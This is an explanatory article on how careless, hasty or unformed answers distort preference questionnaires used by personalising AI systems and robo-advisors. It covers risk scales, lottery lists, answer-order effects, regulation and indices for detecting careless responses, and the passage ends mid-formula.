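# Careless and hasty answers when AI systems ask users for their preferences

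## What are careless and hasty answers, and why do they matter to a system that personalizes?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions, offering choices or collecting ratings. A robo-advisor, an automated service that recommends or manages investments, uses a questionnaire at sign-up. A chatbot shows two replies and asks which is better. The software builds a profile from the answers and acts on it, sometimes for years. That profile can be wrong when users click through without reading, or when they read but give a first impulse that a minute's thought would have changed.

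A stated preference is what a person says they want or would do. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. A revealed preference is what a person's choices imply they want. Suppose the same traveller has paid extra on every past trip to avoid a long layover. The instruction leaves out this dislike of layovers, so an agent that relies on the instruction alone may buy a nonrefundable ticket with an overnight layover.

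Ellis and Huang also compared stated preferences with observed choices when money was at stake. Their 267 subjects chose between two lotteries 13 times, wrote an instruction telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and then chose between 13 new pairs. An agent given the earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, compared with 71% for an agent given only the instruction. Just two of the earlier choices were enough to match the instruction's accuracy. The gap is small, but the subjects stood to earn a bonus from writing a clear instruction, so a stated preference can mislead even when the person is trying to be accurate.

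The split between stated and revealed preferences also appears with chatbots. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) draws on PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries stated their preferences by scoring how important eight qualities of an AI reply, such as being factual, were to them. They then rated real replies from up to four models at a time, and these ratings are closer to revealed preferences.

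### A travel agent with one question

Much of the research on elicitation concerns risk attitude, which is how willing a person is to accept uncertainty for a better expected result. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with two diners. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one, and both think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. One tries for the fashionable restaurant, and the other books the mediocre one. An AI assistant would therefore need more than their tastes and beliefs to choose the right restaurant for each of them.

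In one simple proposal, the system asks users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (completely willing), then sorts them into five classes. For a travel agent AI, each class comes with a time to arrive at the airport before an international flight.

| Answer | Class | Arrival before departure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
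| 4–6 | Default (average aversion) | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

The question comes from survey research. In *Individual Risk Attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) analysed a version from a German household survey, worded as whether the respondent is "generally a person who is fully prepared to take risks" or tries to avoid them. The most common answer was 5. Roughly 7% chose 0, and few chose 10. The answers predict some real behaviour, which makes the question attractive for a system that can only ask once or twice.

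### Five causes of the same click

*More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) describes answering a survey question as a series of steps. The respondent reads the question, recalls what they know about themselves, forms a judgment and translates it onto the scale. The process can fail at any step, and the click looks the same whichever step failed. If five users of the travel agent AI all click 9, the agent might send all five to the airport an hour before departure, even if the process failed for some of them.

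One of them gave a careless answer: she never read the question. She had to complete the form to make a booking, and 9 was close to the "continue" button. *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data* (Ward and Meade, 2023) defines careless responding as failing to read the items or to give them enough attention, so that the data may not reflect where the respondent really stands. This is common enough to plan for. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (Bowling, Huang and DeSimone, 2025) estimates that 5% to 15% of survey responses are careless, and that many more people are careless for part of a survey.

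The next user did read the question, but he thought of a climbing trip he had enjoyed, felt adventurous and clicked 9. If he had pictured a closed gate, he would have clicked 4. His answer was hasty, meaning he has a view that more thought would have brought out.

A third user has flown only twice and has never considered whether she takes risks. The form required a number, so she gave one, and next week she might give a 3. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, correlated only weakly on several issues. They argue that people who rate AI replies for training also give such answers. Checking for blank answers will not identify such users. Only 72 of the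 22,019 people in the German survey left the general risk question unanswered, so if some had no view, nearly all of them gave a number anyway.

The fourth user read the scale backwards. He thought 10 meant "as careful as possible" and chose a number near the top. He meant 1, which should have put him at the airport six hours early, but he will arrive with one hour to spare.

The fifth understood everything and clicked 9 on purpose, though 9 isn't true of her. Perhaps she likes to think of herself as bold, or suspects that the agent will show cautious customers only the expensive flexible tickets. Ertuna and colleagues distinguish this sort of answer from carelessness, which is a lack of effort, because choosing a favourable response takes deliberate effort. Clatterbuck and colleagues leave open whether the desire to make a good impression weakens when the listener is an AI.

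Psychologists who screen questionnaires usually work with a shorter list. *On assessing trait rumination using the Ruminative Response Scale*, a study of a questionnaire about brooding, sorts invalid data into misunderstanding, misrepresentation and careless response. Hasty answers and answers from people who have no opinion don't fit these categories, because in both cases the respondent has understood the question and is being honest, but they matter just as much to a system that must act on the answer.

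Carelessness and haste need different remedies, and the wrong one can make things worse. A careless user needs a reason to look at the screen, perhaps a shorter form or a question asked at the time of booking. A hasty user is already looking, so more time would help, as would a statement of what the answer means in practice, such as arriving one hour before departure.

Neither helps the woman with no opinion, since asking again only produces another number. She needs a reasonable default and some experience to learn what she likes. *Agentic Web* (2025) argues more generally that users often lack fully formed, stable preferences, so an AI agent has to help them work out what they want over time rather than simply ask.

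The designer has to fix the question for the man who read the scale backwards. Repeating it is misleading, because he will click 9 every time and look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the same problem in ratings of AI replies, where one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may answer consistently, so a consistency check will miss the problem. The woman who misreports is consistent too, and clearer wording won't change her answers. She might answer honestly if she knew that the answer affects only her arrival time.

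Answering slowly does not guarantee a reliable answer, because people often have no existing preference to retrieve and instead form one while answering, from whatever the wording and setting bring to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic demonstration, in which a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices although the information is identical. Careful people construct preferences too, so a user can take plenty of time over the risk question and still give an answer that a different phrasing would have changed.

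A sixth user may have clicked 9 because she loves rushing through the terminal, and any correction that shifts her answer is a mistake.

### The lottery list

We can't tell from a single click which user made it. The other basic instrument for measuring risk attitude collects ten answers. Its best-known version is in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). Each of its ten rows offers a choice between two lotteries. Option A, the safe one, pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and Option B, the risky one, pays either $3.85 or $0.10. For both options, the chance of the higher prize is 10% in the first row and rises by 10 percentage points with each row, reaching 100% in the last.

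A is worth more on average in the first four rows, and B is worth more from row 5 on. In row 4, A is worth $1.76 on average and B $1.60. In row 5, A is worth $1.80 and B just under $1.98. Someone who cares only about averages therefore picks A four times and then switches to B. Someone who dislikes risk switches later, giving up some expected money for safety, and someone who enjoys risk switches earlier. Everyone should have switched by row 10, where A pays a sure $2.00 and B a sure $3.85.

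To turn the switching row into a number, Holt and Laury use a standard formula for how much satisfaction a person gets from $x$ dollars:

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

Here $r$ measures risk aversion. It is zero for someone who considers only the average payoff, positive for the risk averse and negative for the risk loving. (At $r = 1$ a logarithm replaces the formula.) Each row has a value of $r$ at which A and B are equally attractive, so the row where a person switches from A to B shows which two values their $r$ lies between. Someone who chooses A in row 6 and B in row 7 must have an $r$ between 0.41 and 0.68, which Holt and Laury label "risk averse". Their labels run from "highly risk loving" to "stay in bed", which is for people who choose A nine or ten times. At these small stakes, about two thirds of their subjects made more than four safe choices.

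In the first round, 28 of 212 subjects switched back from B to A at least once, which no steady attitude to risk would produce. Holt and Laury kept these subjects in and counted safe choices instead of looking for a clean switch. Leaving them out made little difference to the averages. For a single user, though, the count can hide careless answers. Someone who alternates between A and B down the whole list makes five safe choices and is classed as "slightly risk averse", which is an ordinary result. The alternation is still visible in the individual choices, whereas a single answer of 9 on a 0-to-10 scale has no such pattern to check.

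Clatterbuck and colleagues show how a travel planner could use the same method. One itinerary has a long layover, with a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16. The other has a short layover, with a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so a preference between them reflects the user's attitude to the risk of delay. By changing the numbers step by step, the planner could find the point at which the user switches from one itinerary to the other.

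### Proxies, menus and coarse classes

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the list but advise against relying on it. Estimates of risk aversion shift with the size of the stakes, with whether outcomes appear as gains or losses, and with whether people are buying or selling. Even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changes from one method to another. The lists also take effort to complete, so users make mistakes or give up. A model fitted closely to such answers will fit the noise along with the preference. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer five broad classes to a precise figure for $r$ mainly because general self-reports, though cruder, are more stable. The system can refine the class later, one area of life at a time, by watching what the user does or by asking whether the last layover was too long, too short or about right.

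Broad classes limit the effect of small errors. A user who meant 5 but clicked 6 arrives three hours early either way. The classes help much less near their boundaries, where moving from 8 to 9 changes the arrival time by an hour, and they don't help someone who reads the scale backwards.

The harm a bad answer does also depends on whether the AI is meant to be a proxy agent or an off-the-shelf tool, two models that Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast. A proxy agent stands in for its user, as the executor of an estate does, and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool comes with an attitude to risk that its developers have set, and the user picks from a menu. Clatterbuck and colleagues base this menu on the retirement portfolios offered to ordinary American savers. In one example from the broker Charles Schwab, no portfolio is all stocks. The conservative one holds 30%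 stocks and the aggressive one 80%, and Schwab lists their worst losses as 14.0% and 44.4%.

A proxy built on a false answer will repeat the error in every decision it makes for that user. With a menu, the developers limit how extreme the result can be, and a saver who clicked "aggressive" without thinking is shown a 44.4% loss and has a second chance to notice the mistake. Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards the menu, partly because they doubt that anyone can measure individual attitudes well enough to build a good proxy. But they also see a case against it, since some people care about how their affairs are run as well as how they turn out, and an assistant that sends email in a user's name represents that user badly if it is much bolder or more timid than they are.

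### A researcher can drop the respondent

Survey researchers have long dealt with careless respondents by removing them. *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data*, a review, treats removal as a valuable way to reduce error. Ertuna and colleagues gave 1,112 Turkish students a questionnaire containing one item that told them to tick "Neutral". When 126 did not, the researchers repeated their analysis on the other 986. Ellis and Huang excluded six people whose instructions to an AI agent were useless, including two who submitted nothing and one who wrote "select A".

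A travel agent AI doesn't have that option, because a customer who types "select A" still wants a ticket to Washington, and the agent has to choose a flight time.

Researchers deal with careless respondents by identifying them and removing their data, which Bowling and colleagues call "detect-and-delete". They warn that this shrinks the sample and can bias it, because habitually careless respondents tend to be less conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and emotionally stable than the rest. The equivalent in a service would be treating one sort of customer worse than the others.

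The amount of evidence differs too. One stray 9 among several hundred answers barely moves an average, but it may be the only information the travel agent AI has about its user. Some of the usual checks for carelessness compare answers to many pairs of similar items. Bowling and colleagues consider that unworkable in a brief assessment, and a single question provides no pair to compare.

False alarms also do more harm in personalization than in research. A researcher who wrongly drops a careful respondent loses one row of data, but if an agent wrongly rejects a 9 and uses the default, a user who likes to arrive at the last minute has to spend two extra hours in the terminal, even though the agent asked for their preference and they gave it.

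## What do low-effort answers do to a robo-advisor's recommendation?

A robo-advisor gives each answer points, adds them into a risk score and uses the score to assign the client to a risk class. The class determines what the client sees and can buy. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this process at a Chinese firm with about 150,000 clients, where new clients answer 11 questions on subjects such as income, debts, investing experience and tolerance for losses.

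| Risk score | Risk class |
|---|---|
| 18–19 | C1 (most cautious) |
| 20–28 | C2 |
| 29–38 | C3 |
| 39–68 | C4 |
| 69–89 | C5 (boldest) |

The firm also rates its investment products from R1 to R5, and clients can normally buy only up to their own class. Someone with 68 points who wants an R5 fund has to retake the questionnaire and score at least 69. The class also steers clients towards one of three ready-made strategies, which have target shareholdings of 24% (Stable), 33% (Balanced) and 47% (Aggressive). A C5 client's report opens with "Your risk profile is Aggressive", using the name of the riskiest strategy. A C4 client who tries to open an Aggressive account gets a warning.

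One of the 11 questions can override the other 10. It offers five combinations of return and possible loss, from a 4% return with no loss of principal to a 30% return with a possible 40% loss. Anyone who picks the no-loss option automatically goes into C1. A client who clicks at random has a one in five chance of picking it.

The error can also last, because the Chinese firm typically waits two years before prompting clients to answer again. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, 2023) models a robo-advisor that instead keeps returning to the client as their attitude to risk changes.

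Some robo-advisors' recommendations depend on a single answer. For *Trust me, I am a Robo-advisor*, Scherer and Lehner (2022) used scripts to fill in the questionnaires of 16 German robo-advisors in June 2021, and recorded the portfolio that each of about 243,000 combinations of answers produced. At 12 of the 16, the most influential question concerned risk aversion. At three of them (Whitebox, Ginmon and Solidvest), a single question of this kind completely explained the recommendation. Whitebox's ten portfolios hold between 8% and 95% in investments other than bonds, so one careless answer there can put a saver anywhere in that range, and the other answers won't correct it.

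### Random clicks pull people towards the middle

Careless answers make each profile less precise, and the errors cancel out only for people who belong in the middle of the scale.

On the travel agent AI's scale from 0 to 10, someone who clicks at random is equally likely to pick any of the 11 numbers, so their average answer is 5. If their considered answer would have been 5, a random click is too bold as often as it is too cautious. If it would have been 2, the click is 3 points too bold on average, and if it would have been 8, it is 3 points too cautious.

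The same thing happens with the five classes. A user who belongs in the 2–3 class but clicks a number at random has a 64% chance of getting a riskier class, because seven of the 11 numbers (4 to 10) lead to one.

| Class where the user belongs | Random click is too cautious | Random click is right | Random click is too bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| 2–3 | 18% | 18% | 64% |
| 4–6 | 36% | 27% | 36% |
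| 7–8 | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| 9–10 | 82% | 18% | 0% |

These errors barely show in the average for all users. If a share $p$ of users click at random and the considered answers of the whole population average $\mu$, the observed average is

$$(1-p)\mu + 5p = \mu + p(5-\mu)$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 4 and 12% of users click at random, which is within the range Bowling and colleagues estimate. The observed average is then 4.12. A firm that monitors only its average risk score would see nothing wrong, even though 12% of its customers would have been assigned a class at random.

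Random clickers would also make up a large part of the extreme classes. If 5% of attentive users belong in the 9–10 class, they account for 4.4% of all users. Random clickers who pick 9 or 10 add another 2.2%. So about a third of the people the travel agent AI sends to the airport at the last minute would have clicked without reading.

On a longer questionnaire with 11 questions, random errors partly cancel each other, so the total tends to fall near the middle of the range. At the Chinese firm, that would be around 53 points, well inside C4, if the points for each question are evenly spaced. Apart from the one in five who pick the no-loss option, random clickers there would mostly look like ordinary C4 clients.

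German data illustrate how much the scoring matters. Scherer and Lehner tried the possible combinations of answers, so how often each portfolio appears in their data is roughly a random clicker's chance of getting it. At VisualVest, 85% of combinations gave a portfolio with between 30% and 70% in riskier assets. At Cominvest, 26% gave a portfolio with at most 10% in riskier assets and another 13% gave one with more than 90%, so a random clicker there has roughly a 39% chance of an extreme portfolio.

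Some evidence suggests that random answering makes real investors look more risk-tolerant. Researchers grouped people who had completed a financial risk-tolerance questionnaire by how much their answers varied from item to item. The apparently random responders had the highest risk-tolerance scores, the "hyper-consistent" group had the lowest, and conscientious responders were in between. The random responders were also more likely to hold cash in their portfolios, which would be odd if they really were the most risk-tolerant people in the sample.

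The arithmetic above would explain this if most attentive people answer on the cautious side of the middle. But the random responders were also younger and more often single, and they may really have been more willing to take risks. The sorting could also contribute, because someone who picks the most cautious option every time has both a low score and answers that don't vary, which links low scores to high consistency to some extent.

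### The choice of options sets the direction of the error

If random answers drift towards the middle, the direction of the error depends on the level of risk tolerance the designer assigns to the middle. Andersson, Holm and colleagues demonstrated this in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability* by giving two versions of the lottery list to a sample of Danish adults.

Every lottery in the lists is a coin toss. In the version where people should switch early, the safe option pays 30 or 50 Danish crowns. The risky option pays either 5 crowns or a prize that grows from 60 crowns in row 1 to 220 in row 10. Someone who cares only about the average payoff makes two safe choices and switches in row 3. In the late-switching version, the safe option pays 25 or 45 crowns, and the risky prize starts at 40 and grows more slowly at first. The same person makes five safe choices and switches in row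 6.

Now suppose that in each row, with probability $e$, this person stops paying attention and picks at random. On the early-switching list they should choose the safe option in two rows, and they do so with probability $1-e/2$. In the other eight rows they choose it by accident with probability $e/2$. The expected number of safe choices is

$$2\left(1-\frac{e}{2}\right) + 8\cdot\frac{e}{2} = 2 + 3e$$

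So they look risk averse, although they don't mind risk. More generally, someone whose considered choices include $k$ safe ones will make $k + e(5-k)$ safe choices on average, which is the same pull towards 5 as on the 0-to-10 scale.

A slightly risk-averse person, with an $r$ of 0.3 in Holt and Laury's formula, makes three safe choices on the early-switching list and seven on the late-switching one when paying full attention. If their attention lapses in half the rows, the averages become four and six. The same carelessness therefore makes them look more cautious than they are on the early-switching list and bolder than they are on the late-switching one.

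Andersson and colleagues couldn't observe lapses directly, so they used a test of 20 visual puzzles, reasoning that people who do worse on such tests also make more mistakes with lotteries. People with higher test scores tended to make fewer safe choices on the early-switching list (a correlation of −0.073) and more on the late-switching list (0.114). The correlations also had opposite signs among the 905 people who took part in both experiments and switched at least once in each.

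If intelligence made people more or less cautious, the correlation should have had the same sign both times. Andersson and colleagues conclude that the test scores are related to mistakes, not to risk attitude. When they fitted a model that let the rate of mistakes vary with the test score, the link between intelligence and risk aversion disappeared. The correlations are small, though, and a mistake in this experiment can come from confusion rather than carelessness. The researchers had also excluded anyone who chose the same side in all ten rows, which probably removed some of the most careless participants.

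Robo-advisors also ask how long the client plans to invest, and the answer options affect those responses far more. In *Question Design Matters* (2026), Zimmerman, Chin and Bruine de Bruin, a team of US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff and an academic, asked 5,175 Americans which time period mattered most in planning their saving and spending. They randomly gave each participant one of three menus of answers or a blank to fill in.

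| Menu | Shortest period | Longest period | Plan more than a year ahead | Expected from random clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Less than a week | Longer than the next year | 17% | 14% |
| Middle | The next month or less | Longer than 10 years | 30% | 43% |
| Long | The next year or less | Longer than 20 years | 71% | 71% |
| Blank to fill in | – | – | 37% | – |

The last column shows what the results would be if people were equally likely to click each of the seven options, including "I don't do any financial planning", which the researchers counted as a year or less. The actual answers on the short and long menus were very close to this. But at least some people weren't clicking at random, because on every menu, those who reported longer horizons were more likely to have emergency savings and less likely to have had trouble paying for things. Random clicks wouldn't predict either.

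A better explanation is that people took the menu as a hint about what is normal. When Zimmerman and colleagues asked what most people would answer, participants' guesses shifted with the menu just as their own answers had. The researchers suggest that people may work out a planning horizon only when asked, which would make it a constructed preference. Of the three menus, the middle one came closest to what people wrote in the blank, and answers to it best predicted emergency savings and financial hardship.

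A shift of this kind can change the recommended portfolio. Zimmerman and colleagues cite a B&R Financial Group investment questionnaire on which a client with a 4.5-year horizon could get a recommendation to hold only fixed-income investments such as bonds, while one with a 5.5-year horizon could get 40% in shares.

### Putting the boldest answer first

Even when the options stay the same, their order matters. Yan and colleagues first tested this in October 2020 on 3,146 members of the American Association of Individual Investors. Most were men over 60 with more than 20 years of investing experience, so they should be among the people most likely to have a settled view on how much they can bear to lose.

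One question asked respondents how large a loss they could tolerate on a $100,000 investment over a year. Half saw the options listed from a 10% loss to a 40% loss, and the others saw the reverse order. The share who chose the 40% loss rose from 28% when it was listed last to 39% when it was listed first. Order had an even larger effect on answers about the investment horizon, where the share who chose "Beyond my lifespan (estate)" rose from 35% to 50% when that option moved to the top.

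Nothing depended on these answers. To study answers that had consequences, Yan and colleagues began a randomized trial with the Chinese robo-advisor in October 2024. Every question listed the lowest-scoring option first for clients with even account numbers and the highest-scoring option first for those with odd numbers. Of the 7,141 participants, 5,818 were already clients, with an average of about 316,000 yuan at the firm.

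Putting the bold option first instead of the cautious one raised the average risk score by 3.35 points, from 65.2 to 68.5. That is a small change on a scale from 18 to 89, but both averages are just below the 69 points needed for C5, so the share of clients in C5 rose from 48% to 57%. Among 3,142 clients who joined after the trial, when the order no longer depended on account numbers, clients with odd and even account numbers had practically the same scores.

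The order also changed the number of clients in C1, from 161 with the cautious-first form to 78 with the bold-first form. Only 21 people in the trial were placed in C2 or C3, so few people are likely to have reached C1 by scoring almost no points. Most C1 clients probably picked the no-loss option, which was at the top of the cautious-first form and at the bottom of the other. Moving that option seems to have halved the number of people the firm treated as unable to accept any loss.

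Purchases shifted as well. Among the 1,746 clients who bought into the ready-made strategies, those with the bold-first form put about 3,280 yuan more into the Aggressive strategy, or around 12% of the average purchase. The estimate only just passes the usual test for statistical significance. Another weakness is that the bold-first form made clients 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy into any of the strategies. If those who stayed away were mostly cautious, the remaining buyers would look bolder even if nobody had changed their mind about how much to invest.

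Yan and colleagues think the bold-first form put some clients in too high a risk class and steered them towards a strategy they found too risky, which put them off altogether. If so, a wrong score can harm clients even when they don't end up with the wrong portfolio, because they leave their money where it was.

When clients chose funds for themselves, the effects were in the same direction but weaker. Yan and colleagues expect stronger effects in the United States, where a robo-advisor typically invests the money automatically once the client has answered the questions and funded the account. They haven't tested this, and their data cover only a few months, which is too short to show whether the affected clients ended up poorer.

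### Are these people careless or undecided?

An investor who picks the top option may not have read the others, or may have read them all, had no firm view, and been influenced by the first. The American survey also included factual questions, so it can be used to estimate how many people were simply clicking the top option.

The 40% loss option gained about 10 percentage points when it moved from the bottom of the list to the top, but respondents who click the top option whatever the question is probably don't explain all of that gain. If they did, they would make up about one respondent in ten and would shift the answers to other questions by the same amount. The survey also asked for the respondent's gender, with "Female" first on one form and "Male" first on the other, so the share of men should have been about 10 points higher on the second form. It was 0.9 points higher, with a margin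 of error that makes anything much above 3 points unlikely.

Blind clicking therefore can't explain most of the effect, at least among these investors. People who sign up on a phone while doing something else might behave differently.

This doesn't rule out a milder form of low effort. People can give their age or gender without thinking, but deciding how large a loss they could stand takes some work. A respondent who doesn't feel like doing it may answer hastily, reading down the list and stopping at the first answer that seems acceptable. Yan and colleagues favour another explanation, anchoring, in which people start from the first value they see and don't move far enough away from it, which can happen even when they are trying hard. Both explanations predict an order effect on difficult questions and almost none on easy ones, which matches the survey results.

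Results for the other opinion questions were mixed. The order had no measurable effect on answers about whether wearing a mask reduces the risk of COVID-19 infection. Most people had probably made up their minds about that by late 2020, which suggests that order has less effect on settled opinions. But the order did slightly shift answers about whom people would vote for, even within a week of the presidential election. Perhaps few people switched candidates, since each candidate had both a "definitely" and a "likely" option, and the order could have moved people between those two.

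The effect persisted in the trial in China even though clients had money at stake. We can't tell from the trial whether those clients were hasty, in which case more time would have helped, or had no settled tolerance for losses.

Yan and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing the cause. The firm asks two different questions about risk tolerance, one with the riskiest option listed first and the other with it listed last, and averages the results. If a client leans slightly towards whichever option comes first, the two errors roughly cancel. A client who picks the first option both times gets a score in the middle, which is better than being pushed to one end but still wrong for anyone whose risk tolerance is very high or very low.

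### Questions that don't affect the portfolio

A careless answer can also have no effect on the recommendation, because firms ask some questions that they don't use. *To Advise, or Not to Advise* (Ross, 2019) summarizes a 2016 audit of 13 robo-advisors in Germany, Britain and the United States, which found that some questions had no bearing on the risk assessment. *An Evaluation of Robo-Advisor Risk Assessment Questionnaires in Selected Asia Pacific Economies* (Lai and Chow, 2023) reports that the robo-advisors in that audit asked about ten questions on average and used roughly 60% of them.

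Lai and Chow then examined 30 robo-advisors in seven Asia-Pacific economies. They created conservative, moderate and aggressive versions of a fictional 40-year-old sales worker who earned about $2,300 a month, and compared the portfolios recommended for each. Most of the firms did not use the answers to all of their questions. The client's own choice of how to divide the money between types of investment had the strongest influence, so some of these firms mostly recommended what the client had already asked for.

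It is hard to prove that a question never matters by testing only three versions of one customer. Scherer and Lehner make a related criticism of the 2016 audit, which compared answers with portfolios one question at a time and tried only some of the combinations, so it could miss a question that matters only alongside others. Their own, more thorough test still supports the general finding. For both Ginmon and Solidvest, one of the eight inputs analyzed determined the portfolio. In almost all of the 16 questionnaires, inputs beyond the three most influential added little to the explanation of the portfolio.

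A question whose answer the robo-advisor doesn't use can't distort the portfolio directly, but it uses up some of the client's patience, and a question that does affect the recommendation may come later. *Advice to ESMA* (2017), from the stakeholder group (SMSG) of the European Union's securities regulator, accepts that a detailed profile takes many questions but warns that clients may turn against the whole process if some seem irrelevant.

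The questions that do count may be too few to give a stable score. Ross reports that most of the 13 questionnaires fell short of the required level of Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability. Alpha rises when the answers to different questions agree more with each other, and also when there are more questions. For $k$ questions with equally variable answers and an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ between them, it is

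$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\bar{r}}$$

With ten questions and an average correlation of 0.2 between them, alpha is 0.71. If the firm uses only six of the ten, alpha falls to 0.60. For comparison, *The Grable and Lytton Risk-Tolerance Scale* (Kuznaik, Rabbani and colleagues, 2015) reports an alpha of 0.77 for an established academic questionnaire, based on 160,279 sets of answers.

Careless users can lower Cronbach's alpha by clicking at random, which weakens the correlations between answers, or raise it by choosing the same position for every question. A sound questionnaire can also have a low alpha, because a robo-advisor has good reason to ask about both income and tolerance for losses, and a client's answers to the two need not agree. Alpha is most informative for questions that are all meant to measure risk attitude, and some robo-advisors ask only one or two such questions.

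### What regulators expect when answers conflict

European rules require investment firms to check that a recommendation suits the client. They also cover robo-advice, which ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* define as investment advice or portfolio management through an automated or semi-automated system that clients use directly. Under the 2018 version of the guidelines, which Scherer and Lehner quote, firms were to watch for contradictions in what a client had told them and "contact the client to resolve any material potential inconsistencies". Its two examples were a client with little knowledge or experience and an aggressive attitude to risk, and a client with a cautious risk profile and ambitious goals.

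Contacting the client is sensible because neither combination proves carelessness. A beginner may be willing to risk losing money, and Scherer and Lehner point out that economic theory gives no particular reason why inexperienced people should take less risk. Three of the German firms nevertheless gave experience more weight than any other answer, which Scherer and Lehner attribute to worries about regulation. At those firms, a careless answer about past investments can distort the recommendation more than one about risk.

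According to Zimmerman and colleagues, the SEC's 2019 interpretation of US advisers' duties treats the client's time horizon as one factor that may matter, and Regulation Best Interest, from the same year, requires brokers to determine whether a recommendation is appropriate for the investor. FINRA, which oversees American brokers on the industry's behalf, expects them to assess a client's risk tolerance before giving any advice. In 2021 the SEC asked for information about robo-advisors, including how firms deal with inaccurate data and how an adviser can override the algorithm's recommendation.

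CFA Institute's *Trusting Clients’ Financial Risk Tolerance Survey Scores (Summary)* (2019) describes how a firm can use clients' survey answers alone to choose whom to contact about doubtful responses. It draws on 3,110 clients of advisory firms who completed a 25-question risk survey at least twice between 2001 and 2009. The clients whose answers varied most from question to question also had the least stable scores from one survey to the next, and changes in their circumstances did not readily explain this. It recommends resurveying the 20% of clients with the most variable answers, while leaving room for the adviser's judgment.

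The Chinese firm's rule on R5 funds gives C4 clients a different reason to retake the questionnaire, which is that they want to buy those funds. They therefore have a motive to claim more tolerance for risk, whether or not their attitude has changed. The rule is hard to get around without retaking the questionnaire, and only 19 clients in the trial bought R5 products while still in C4.

Checking for contradictions won't catch the order effect. The bold-first form listed the boldest option first in all 11 questions, so a client who favours options near the top gives answers that are all a little too bold but consistent with each other. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, concedes in its response *ESMA consultation on guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability* that the way a firm presents its questions can influence the answers, but calls unbiased answers an unattainable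 goal. Yan and colleagues worry more about firms that might not want unbiased answers. A robo-advisor that earns more from risky products could put the bold answers first, sell more of those products and truthfully say that it had followed the client's stated preferences.

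## How can careless answers be detected?

A contradiction between two answers is one sign that a client wasn't reading, and survey researchers have found many others. They usually turn each sign into a detection index, a number computed from a person's answers or timing, and flag everyone beyond some cutoff as probably careless. Two measures of how well an index works are its sensitivity, the share of careless respondents it flags, and its specificity, the share of careful respondents it doesn't flag.

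Researchers use many indices because careless people don't all answer the same way. Some click at random, some give the same answer to every question, and some zigzag from 1 to 5 and back. An index that catches one habit often misses the others. According to *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data*, a person who fails one test can even be less likely to fail another.

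### Time per question

The simplest index is the average time someone took per question. A common rule flags anyone who averages less than two seconds, so on a ten-question form the limit is 20 seconds. Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues point out in *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* (2021) that an advantage of timing is that nobody has to guess in advance which pattern a careless person will click.

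The two-second rule misses careless people who answer slowly. In *Using Markov Chains to Detect Careless Responding in Survey Research*, Biemann, Koch-Bayram and colleagues tried it on two large public datasets, from a 50-question personality test and a 48-question test of career interests. It caught 80% of the 1,672 people who gave the same answer to every question on the personality test, but only 46% of the 388 who did so on the career interests test.

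An average response time can also hide careless answers. Someone who answers nine questions in a second each, then is interrupted and takes a minute on the tenth, averages 6.9 seconds. Timing each question separately avoids this problem, but it can still wrongly flag people who read quickly or are already sure of their answer. *Myths and realities*, a paper on effort in self-report tests, makes the same point about students who read fast but are still trying.

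### Three indices on one risk questionnaire

Suppose a robo-advisor asks clients to rate ten statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Five are bold, such as "I could watch my savings fall by a fifth without selling", and five are cautious (numbers 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9). Statements 6 to 10 are the opposites of statements 1 to 5, in the same order. The firm calculates a risk score by reversing the answers to the cautious statements, so that a 1 becomes a 5, and then adding up all ten answers.

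| Client | Answers, 1 to 10 | Risk score | Longest run | Correlation of opposites | Spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 2 5 3 2 2 4 1 3 3 | 39 | 2 | −0.94 | 0.74 |
| Random | 3 1 5 2 2 1 4 4 5 2 | 33 | 2 | −0.06 | 1.49 |
| Straight-lining | 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 | 30 | 10 | none | 1.05 |

The scores themselves look ordinary. They can run from 10 to 50, and all three clients are somewhere in the middle or above it.

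The longest run of identical answers identifies the straight-liner, but it can't distinguish the random client from the careful one, and it would miss someone who alternated between 4 and 5. It works here only because the statements are mixed. If all ten were bold, a client who really was bold might agree with all of them and look like a straight-liner.

The next index checks whether people contradict themselves. If $a_j$ is the answer to one statement in pair $j$ and $b_j$ is the answer to its opposite, the index is the correlation between the two across all the pairs:

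$$r = \frac{\sum_j (a_j-\bar a)(b_j-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j-\bar a)^2 \, \sum_j (b_j-\bar b)^2}}$$

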